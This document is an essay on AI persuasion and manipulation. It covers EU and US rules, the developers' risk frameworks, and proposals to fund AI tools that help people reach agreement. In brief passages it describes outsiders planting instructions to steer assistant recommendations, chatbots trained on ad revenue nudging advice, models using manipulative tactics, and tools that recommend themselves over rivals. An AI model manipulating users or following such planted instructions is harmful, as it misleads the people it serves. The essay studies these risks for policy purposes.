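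Competing messages and fading effects protect public opinion fairly well. A campaign's opponents answer it, and most of the shift from a single conversation disappears within months. But neither offers much protection against a scam. The victim only has to believe the story until the money is gone, and no opponent is in the private chat to answer it. The effect of a false story released two days before an election also has little time to fade before people vote.

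Platforms face the fewest of these limits. They already have people's attention, they can repeat a message for years, and a rival can't pay to change the ranking formula. Users can leave, but only if they notice the steering or dislike the result.

### What the law covers

| Rule | What it restricts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI that manipulates or deceives people, or exploits their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm | These bans have applied since February 2025 |
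| EU Digital Services Act | Manipulative design on online platforms, and ads that use profiling to target children or rely on sensitive data | Has applied in full since February 2024 |
| EU political-advertising regulation | Targeting political ads online without people's explicit consent, or by profiling them with sensitive data | Has applied since October 2025 |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Manipulative design by any business that sells to consumers | Proposed in November 2026 |
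| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Unfair or deceptive business practices | In force, with no specific rules on AI persuasion |

The AI Act's ban on manipulation applies only if a system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The person must also make a decision they otherwise would not have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A chatbot that persuades someone to buy a novel they don't enjoy would not meet the harm requirement. The Act's preamble says that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

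In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. It found that X's blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts were genuine, that its archive of ads was inadequate, and that it had obstructed researchers. In February 2026, the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design, including endless scrolling and personalized recommendations, also broke the law. The TikTok case deals more directly with how feeds affect people's habits. The Act also requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to elections and to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling.

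Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU before the political-advertising regulation took effect, and Meta called the regulation's requirements unworkable. Their withdrawal made targeting harder for both covert operators and honest candidates, and may have hurt new parties most, since they have few followers to reach for free. But politicians can still post, and the platforms still rank their posts. The strictest rules on political targeting apply to ads, even though experiments have found clearer effects on opinion from X's ranking than from political ads.

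The Digital Services Act bans manipulative design only on online platforms, and the ban excludes practices that consumer or data-protection law already addresses. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would close this gap. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), its ban would apply to any business with an online interface, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread violations.

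The European Commission considered a general ban on personalized ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but left it out of the proposed Digital Fairness Act. The proposal would ban ads based on profiling if the business is reasonably certain that the person is a child, or if the profiling uses sensitive data such as health or religion. An advertiser could still target an adult whose browsing suggests loneliness or debt, unless another rule applied. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the proposal's recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable, but question whether it will protect people who deal with AI agents. The European Parliament and the member states still have to approve the proposal, which would take effect a year after becoming law.

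The United States has no general federal law on targeted advertising, and its constitution strongly protects political speech. The FTC acts mostly against individual companies, as it did against Amazon. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from user engagement. The orders requested information and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

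### Influence without an ad

Suppose a 22-year-old asks a chatbot how to impress at a job interview, and it starts by talking about her clothes. Barcay (2025), in *Advertising is Coming to AI. It's Going to Be a Disaster*, asks how she could tell whether this is good advice or the result of training on ad revenue, since clothing shops pay more for ads than career advisers do. If it is the result of training, no shop has paid for a mention, so the answer contains no ad to label. Everything the chatbot tells her may be true, and the harm to her is small. Existing rules would be hard to apply to this case, though it could affect millions of people.

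Qiu and Mei propose measuring such influence in much the same way as an ad's lift:

influence = P(product recommended | with the commercial change) − P(product recommended | without it).

If a brand of jacket appears in 12% of answers with the change and 8% without it, the influence is four percentage points. Only the company can easily run both versions, so a regulator would need access to its systems. Qiu and Mei also point out that the right remedy depends on who is steering the answers. Disclosure suits a paying advertiser, competition law suits a company that favours its own products, and better security suits outsiders who plant instructions, as the 31 companies in Microsoft's report did. They add that nobody has a good way to detect or disclose influence that frames a subject or slowly changes what a person wants.

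Privacy law has a related gap because, as Kopp notes, lawmakers designed it around stored records about identifiable people. A system can now infer from a few messages that someone is anxious, adjust its approach and keep no record of the inference. European data-protection law may still cover this if the person is identifiable, but regulators would have little to inspect afterwards.

Foreign operators and fraudsters pose a simpler problem. Most of what they do is already illegal, and the difficulty is finding and arresting them.

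### What AI developers track

OpenAI and Google have reached opposite decisions about whether to treat manipulation as a severe risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which moved persuasion out of the framework, requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI didn't explain there which of these conditions persuasion fails. It seems most likely to fail the last one, because a society can notice a propaganda campaign and respond to it, but can't undo the release of a pathogen.

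An AI safety researcher outside the company told Fortune the decision was reasonable, since persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and its dangers are less clear-cut than those of biological weapons. A critic told the magazine the decision was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had left persuasion off even its list of risks to research, which is for dangers that don't yet meet the five conditions.

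Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, where this could reasonably lead to additional, severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. If a model reached it, Google would have to show that its safeguards had made the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model publicly.

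Google also thinks harm from manipulation would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself. It uses this as a reason not to require the most expensive protection against theft of the model, whereas under OpenAI's conditions, slow, reversible harm is a reason not to track a risk at all. Google's approach seems better suited to this risk, because slow harm can still be severe and a company that doesn't measure it may notice too late. But Google's threshold is vague. A model that moves opinion by 13 points in one conversation changes beliefs substantially, but Google largely decides whether it does so "systematically" and with severe consequences.

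To inform that judgment, Google DeepMind (2026) measures how much a model changes people's beliefs and behaviour (efficacy) and how readily it uses manipulative tactics (propensity). It compares people who talk to a model with people who get no AI, and tests models with and without explicit instructions to manipulate. A model could score high on one measure and low on the other. For example, a model that seldom manipulates unless told to would worry Google less as an assistant but could still be useful to a propagandist.

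OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, mainly because of its models' hacking ability. When it rated its Astra model in *Path to Astra* on 1 September, it still used the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement. Anthropic left persuasion out of its October 2024 safety policy, saying that nobody yet understood the capability well enough to make commitments about it.

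European rules partly override these choices. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as one of four severe risks that the makers of the most capable models must assess. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, but Meta refused. OpenAI must therefore assess manipulation for European regulators, even though its own framework doesn't track that risk.

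## Did influence come before agreement, and does the order matter for collective decisions?

Companies put software for influencing people into wide use years before anyone did the same with software for settling public disagreements. In contests against people, the order is less clear:

| | Influence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Wide deployment | Search ads from 2000, ranked social feeds from about 2009 | eBay's dispute software in the 2000s, Community Notes worldwide from December 2022; AI mediators remain mostly experimental |
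| People reached | Billions, many times a day | Hundreds of millions of X users who may see a note, thousands in a large Polis consultation |
| Money | More than $1 trillion a year in ad spending | Probably under $100 million a year for AI tools |
| First published win over people | 2026, against champion debaters and professional canvassers | 2024, against ordinary people with some training |

Tools for influencing people are clearly ahead of tools for helping them agree in deployment, reach and funding. Commerce also built some early tools for agreement, such as eBay's software for resolving simple disputes, but the big gap is with tools for agreeing on public questions, which have no commercial sponsor.

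The last row reverses the order, but it doesn't show that mediation came first because the human opponents differed too much. The dates are similar when the opponents are amateurs. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbots seemed to match or beat ordinary people at persuasion, and these appeared within about a year of the mediation result. Nobody has published a contest between an AI mediator and professional ones, so there is no mediation date to compare with 2026. The dates also depend on when researchers held the contests. The winning mediator ran on a language model from 2022 and might have won sooner if someone had tested it.

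Tessler and colleagues say that human mediators can compete with the machine in groups of up to five, but that nobody could combine a thousand opinions by hand. A large staff can do it slowly, as in their example of the American system for allocating donated kidneys, which patients, doctors and officials redesigned through 20 years of repeated public consultation. Doctors and patient groups praised the result, which weighs ten factors. With large groups, the machine's main advantages are therefore speed and reach, as they are in advertising.

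### Why a head start might last

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people probably can't stop a technology with large commercial potential, but may be able to affect how fast technologies develop and in what order. He called for "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. For example, he wanted to advance vaccines and antiviral drugs and hold back biological weapons.

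In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues suggest the principle could guide research budgets, regulation and philanthropy. The working-paper version gives low-emission technologies as a precedent, since governments have favoured them as substitutes for more harmful ones. Advertising fits Bostrom's premise well, because it was so profitable that little could have stopped it. On his view, people had a better chance of speeding up the tools for agreement than of stopping advertising.

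A head start matters only if its effects last. Lukas Finnveden gives reasons why they might in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. "Epistemics" here means how people find out what is true. One of his reasons is that a public that is bad at judging sources will also be bad at judging which new tools would help, so a poor start can perpetuate itself.

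Finnveden also thinks people are more willing to invest in an impartial method before they know what it will conclude. If a town adopts an AI mediator before anyone proposes closing the street, shopkeepers and cyclists can both expect a fair hearing. Once its first statement favours closing the street at weekends, the shopkeepers have a reason to oppose the mediator itself.

Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes another risk, "trust lock-in", in which people come to rely on the tools that arrive first, and those tools may then recommend themselves over their rivals. An ad-funded assistant with hundreds of millions of users would be hard to displace, even if a neutral one gave better advice.

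Influence can shape the law too. In Taiwan, a 2015 discussion on Polis contributed to new rules for Uber. In California in 2020, Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, a ballot measure that let them keep treating their drivers as contractors, and it passed with 59% of the vote. The ads may have changed few votes, since field experiments on political ads have found small effects. But the companies also wrote the measure. Voters could only accept or reject it, so the ballot gave drivers, passengers and companies no chance to look for terms they could all accept.

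### Speeding up tools for agreement

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) applies Bostrom's idea to software for reasoning and coordination. It argues that when AI is advancing quickly, even a small speed-up could bring a remedy into use before the danger it addresses arrives. Markets will eventually supply most valuable tools, so deliberate effort is unlikely to bring one forward by decades, but it might bring forward a tool with little commercial demand by months or even years. One group can often speed up a useful tool without the wide agreement that delaying a harmful one may require.

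Forethought suggests fairly ordinary methods: collecting specialized training data, writing tests that developers can try to beat, and preparing institutions to adopt the results. For mediation, that might mean recording a thousand real cases with the parties' consent and checking a year later which agreements had held. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* favour general datasets over improvements designed for one model, because predictions about future models are unreliable.

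One of the tools proposed in Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* is similar to the Habermas Machine. It would interview between 3 and 300 people separately, map where they agree and disagree, and revise its proposals until they had broad support. Forethought considers this fairly feasible with current models but expects more trouble with high-stakes negotiation, which would need better security and AI delegates that reliably serve the people they represent.

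Michael Nielsen, a scientist who writes about technological risk, doubts that anyone can sort technologies so neatly. His *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) gives the example of a missile shield, which looks defensive but could make its owner more willing to strike first. Tools for agreement are similarly ambiguous. Forethought acknowledges that they could help companies fix prices or a small group plan a coup. Persuasive AI can also protect people. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories.

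Nielsen also disputes Bostrom's premise, arguing that public opposition can make a technology so costly that companies stop developing it, as may have happened with some kinds of nuclear power. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU, which supports his point because regulation made them give up part of a profitable business.

I would take these objections as reasons to choose projects carefully, not as reasons to drop the idea.

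### Has early influence weakened the public?

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, argue that ad-funded platforms have made public deliberation harder because unlimited posting lets a few accounts dominate, reply buttons encourage quarrels, and the business model rewards content that keeps people scrolling. If they are right, early influence tools have already made mediation harder for any AI that attempts it later.

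The broadest review, *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022), gives this some support. It covers 496 articles from around the world. Most studies of trust linked heavier use of digital media with lower trust in institutions, and most studies of polarization, populism and hatred also found harmful links. But heavier users also tended to take part in politics more and, less consistently, to know more about it. The harmful links were more pronounced in established democracies, while many of the beneficial ones appeared in autocracies and newer democracies.

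Only 24 of the articles offered causal evidence on these questions. In the others, distrust may have led people to go online, rather than internet use causing distrust. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues also counted every kind of internet use, including reading a newspaper's website, so their review is not a test of advertising or ranking.

Experiments have mostly found weaker effects. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues showed nearly 9,000 people real videos on a site that resembled YouTube. Making the recommendations one-sided had little effect on their opinions. *The Politics Attention Makes* (2026) describes similar results from Meta's experiments during the 2020 election.

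The effect on knowledge depends partly on what people read. In *Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust*, researchers gave people an incentive to follow the news on social media, and they became better informed and more trusting. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* notes that political misinformation is a tiny part of what circulates on social media, and that a survey that followed Americans in 2016 found no clear relation between Facebook use and false political beliefs.

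This is modest support for the claim that order matters. Short experiments on individuals would miss a slow change in politics as a whole, but nobody has shown that such a change left people less able to deliberate. The studies also measure trust, knowledge and hostility, not whether towns or countries made worse decisions. Enríquez and colleagues cite evidence that people who take part in organized deliberation learn about the issue and more readily accept an outcome they dislike if the process seems fair. That evidence doesn't measure how much harm the platforms have done.

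### The same models can do both jobs

A language model that can argue for closing the street can also look for a compromise. If one general model can do both, a head start in influence shouldn't last long once somebody decides to build a tool for finding agreement. Tessler and colleagues say developers could build a version of their mediator by giving ordinary chatbots suitable instructions.

The Habermas Machine outperformed a larger prompted model, which suggests that specialized training still helps. The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time and found that the simulated election, which relies on that training, contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the system's statements.

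But the training data came from only about 2,110 people. If each of them spent two hours on it at £12 an hour, the rate Hackenburg and colleagues paid ordinary participants, the total would be

2,110 × 2 × £12 = £50,640.

A single foundation could afford that many times over. According to Forethought, the main obstacle to tools for reasoning in 2024 was the limits of the models. By 2026, it says, many useful tools were possible, but few people had put in the work to build them. As AI makes software easier to write, Forethought expects the harder problems to be paying for computation, checking that the tools are right, and getting people to trust and use them.

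Polis, a tool for finding agreement, shows that an early start can achieve little on its own. Its founders began work in 2012, Taiwan used it successfully in 2015, and its code is free. Most governments still don't use it, although it had about a decade's lead over chatbots that could beat champion debaters. If agreement tools had arrived before advertising systems, they might have gone largely unused too.

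AI also can't remove all the work of deliberating. It can summarize thousands of comments with little effort, prompt people to reflect before they post, and moderate discussions. But Enríquez and colleagues warn that understanding other people's views is slow, and that a tool that rushes people through it loses much of the benefit.

A short delay could still matter in the last weeks before a referendum, though it would hardly affect a county planning for 2050. Enríquez and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, a mediator built on technology six months out of date would get only about a third as much for each dollar as an up-to-date persuader (the square root of 10 is about 3.2).

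On this evidence, which came first, the tools for influence or the tools for agreement, matters less than who has a reason to pay for each tool and who has to use it.

### A campaign that moves 2% of the voters it reaches

Suppose a million people vote in an election with two candidates. One campaign reaches a tenth of them and lastingly moves 2% of the people it reaches from the rival to its own candidate:

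change in vote share = 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points.

That is 2,000 votes. The rival loses every vote that the campaign's candidate gains, so the gap between them changes by 0.4 points. The campaign changes the winner only if its candidate would otherwise have lost by less than 0.4 points. If the rival runs an equally effective campaign, the rival wins the 2,000 votes back and the result doesn't change.

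The 2% is an assumption. In the contest with expert persuaders, opinion about a policy showed a lasting shift of about two points on average, which could happen without anyone changing their vote.

The two campaigns may not be equal:

| Situation | Campaign A | Campaign B | Change in A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal campaigns | Reaches 10%, moves 2% of them | Reaches 10%, moves 2% of them | 0 |
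| Only A has the better model | Reaches 10%, moves 2% | Reaches 10%, moves 0.5% | +0.15 points |
| A has three times the reach | Reaches 30%, moves 2% | Reaches 10%, moves 2% | +0.40 points |
| The model argues less well for B | Reaches 10%, moves 2% | Reaches 10%, moves 1% | +0.10 points |

In this example, reach matters more than a better model. Even if B's campaign persuaded nobody, A's advantage would be 0.2 points, half of what it gains by reaching three times as many people. An early lead in ads and feeds could therefore matter more in an election than one in chatbots.

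The last row is a case that Hackenburg and colleagues raise. Both campaigns may have access to the same model, but the company that built it can decide which positions it will argue for, and equal access doesn't remove that power. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that cheap persuasion could let small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents who can afford professional persuaders. Wide access to persuasive AI could therefore make money less decisive in some contests.

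### Errors that everyone shares

Rival campaigns can't cancel out an error they both make. Suppose voters are also deciding whether to build a bypass, and both campaigns use chatbots that understate its cost. If each campaign reaches a different tenth of the voters, and the error switches 2% of the voters it reaches to yes, the yes vote rises by 0.4 percentage points. If every voter hears the same error from the same assistant, it rises by 2 points.

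The French mathematician Condorcet showed in the 18th century why groups can be right more often than their members when people make mistakes independently. Suppose 101 residents vote on a factual question, such as whether closing the street would reduce the shops' sales. If each has an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

Suppose the residents of a town all ask the same assistant, which is right 90% of the time, and believe its answers. Each resident is much better informed than before, but the majority is right only 90% of the time, because when the assistant is wrong, everyone is wrong. Even without the assistant, people's mistakes are never fully independent, since they read the same newspapers and talk to each other. A town that starts out badly misinformed could still do better with the assistant.

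People may not notice such errors. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants who heard more inaccurate claims felt they had learned a lot, as did those who heard more accurate claims. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

Finnveden proposes measuring "asymmetric persuasion", which compares how well an AI persuades people of true things with how well it persuades them of anything. If AI were much more persuasive when it told the truth, more persuasion could improve collective decisions. Finnveden cites a test in which models seemed significantly better at persuading people of true things, but Hackenburg and colleagues found accurate and inaccurate claims about equally persuasive. For now, how accurate people's beliefs end up being depends heavily on the companies that build the models.

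### Public money, platform duties and user choice

Public purchasing most directly addresses the lack of a sponsor. A tax of 0.1% on the $1.34 trillion that advertisers are expected to spend in 2026 would raise $1.34 billion, more than 13 times a generous guess at what the world spends on AI tools for agreement. Austria has taxed online advertising at 5% since 2020, so such a tax is workable, although Google passed the cost on to its advertisers.

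Governments could also pay for results. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to buying pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, on terms set in advance. A similar fund could promise to buy an AI mediator if it matched professional mediators in real disputes and the agreements still held a year later. Testing for this would also provide the missing comparison between AI and skilled human mediators.

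People might not use the mediator even if it were funded. The EU's free website for consumer disputes attracted few cases, partly because traders could ignore it. A council that buys a mediator would probably also have to promise to act on the results or publicly explain why not. The council might prefer a supplier that gave it convenient answers, so somebody else should check the system. Forethought suggests that organizations with good incentives but little money could publish evaluations of such tools, which may cost less than building the tools.

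Legal duties on platforms could reach more people, since the platforms already have the audience. A regulator could require the largest ones to test less hostile rankings and publish the results. The feed experiments suggest that such rankings would only slightly reduce the time people spend on the platforms, but also that each user would benefit only a little.

Finnveden suggests banning payments to developers of conversational AI to make their systems favour the payer. This would stop a publisher from paying a developer to have its assistant promote the publisher's books, but could still allow a labelled ad beside the answer. He also suggests forbidding an AI from systematically telling different audiences contradictory things. An inspector could test this by asking a campaign's chatbot about the street, first as a shopkeeper and then as a cyclist. Finnveden warns that broader laws against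 false statements could become political weapons. These rules would limit manipulation but wouldn't fund efforts to help people agree.

The third option is to let users choose how platforms rank their feeds. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) includes recommenders designed to promote what users will still endorse in the long run, which could help people who scroll longer than they want to. But choosing a new ranking doesn't undo the effects of an earlier feed, since users of X kept following the accounts the platform's algorithm had led them to.

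User choice also leaves part of the public-good problem unsolved. If a cyclist picks a calmer feed and becomes easier to negotiate with, the shopkeepers get some of the benefit, so she has too little reason to pick it. Enríquez and colleagues add that users may prefer agreement and reassurance to being challenged. They want developers to judge AI used for deliberation by how informed and representative the discussion is, not by engagement. A tool built to that standard might lose users to a more flattering one, and would probably still need public money.
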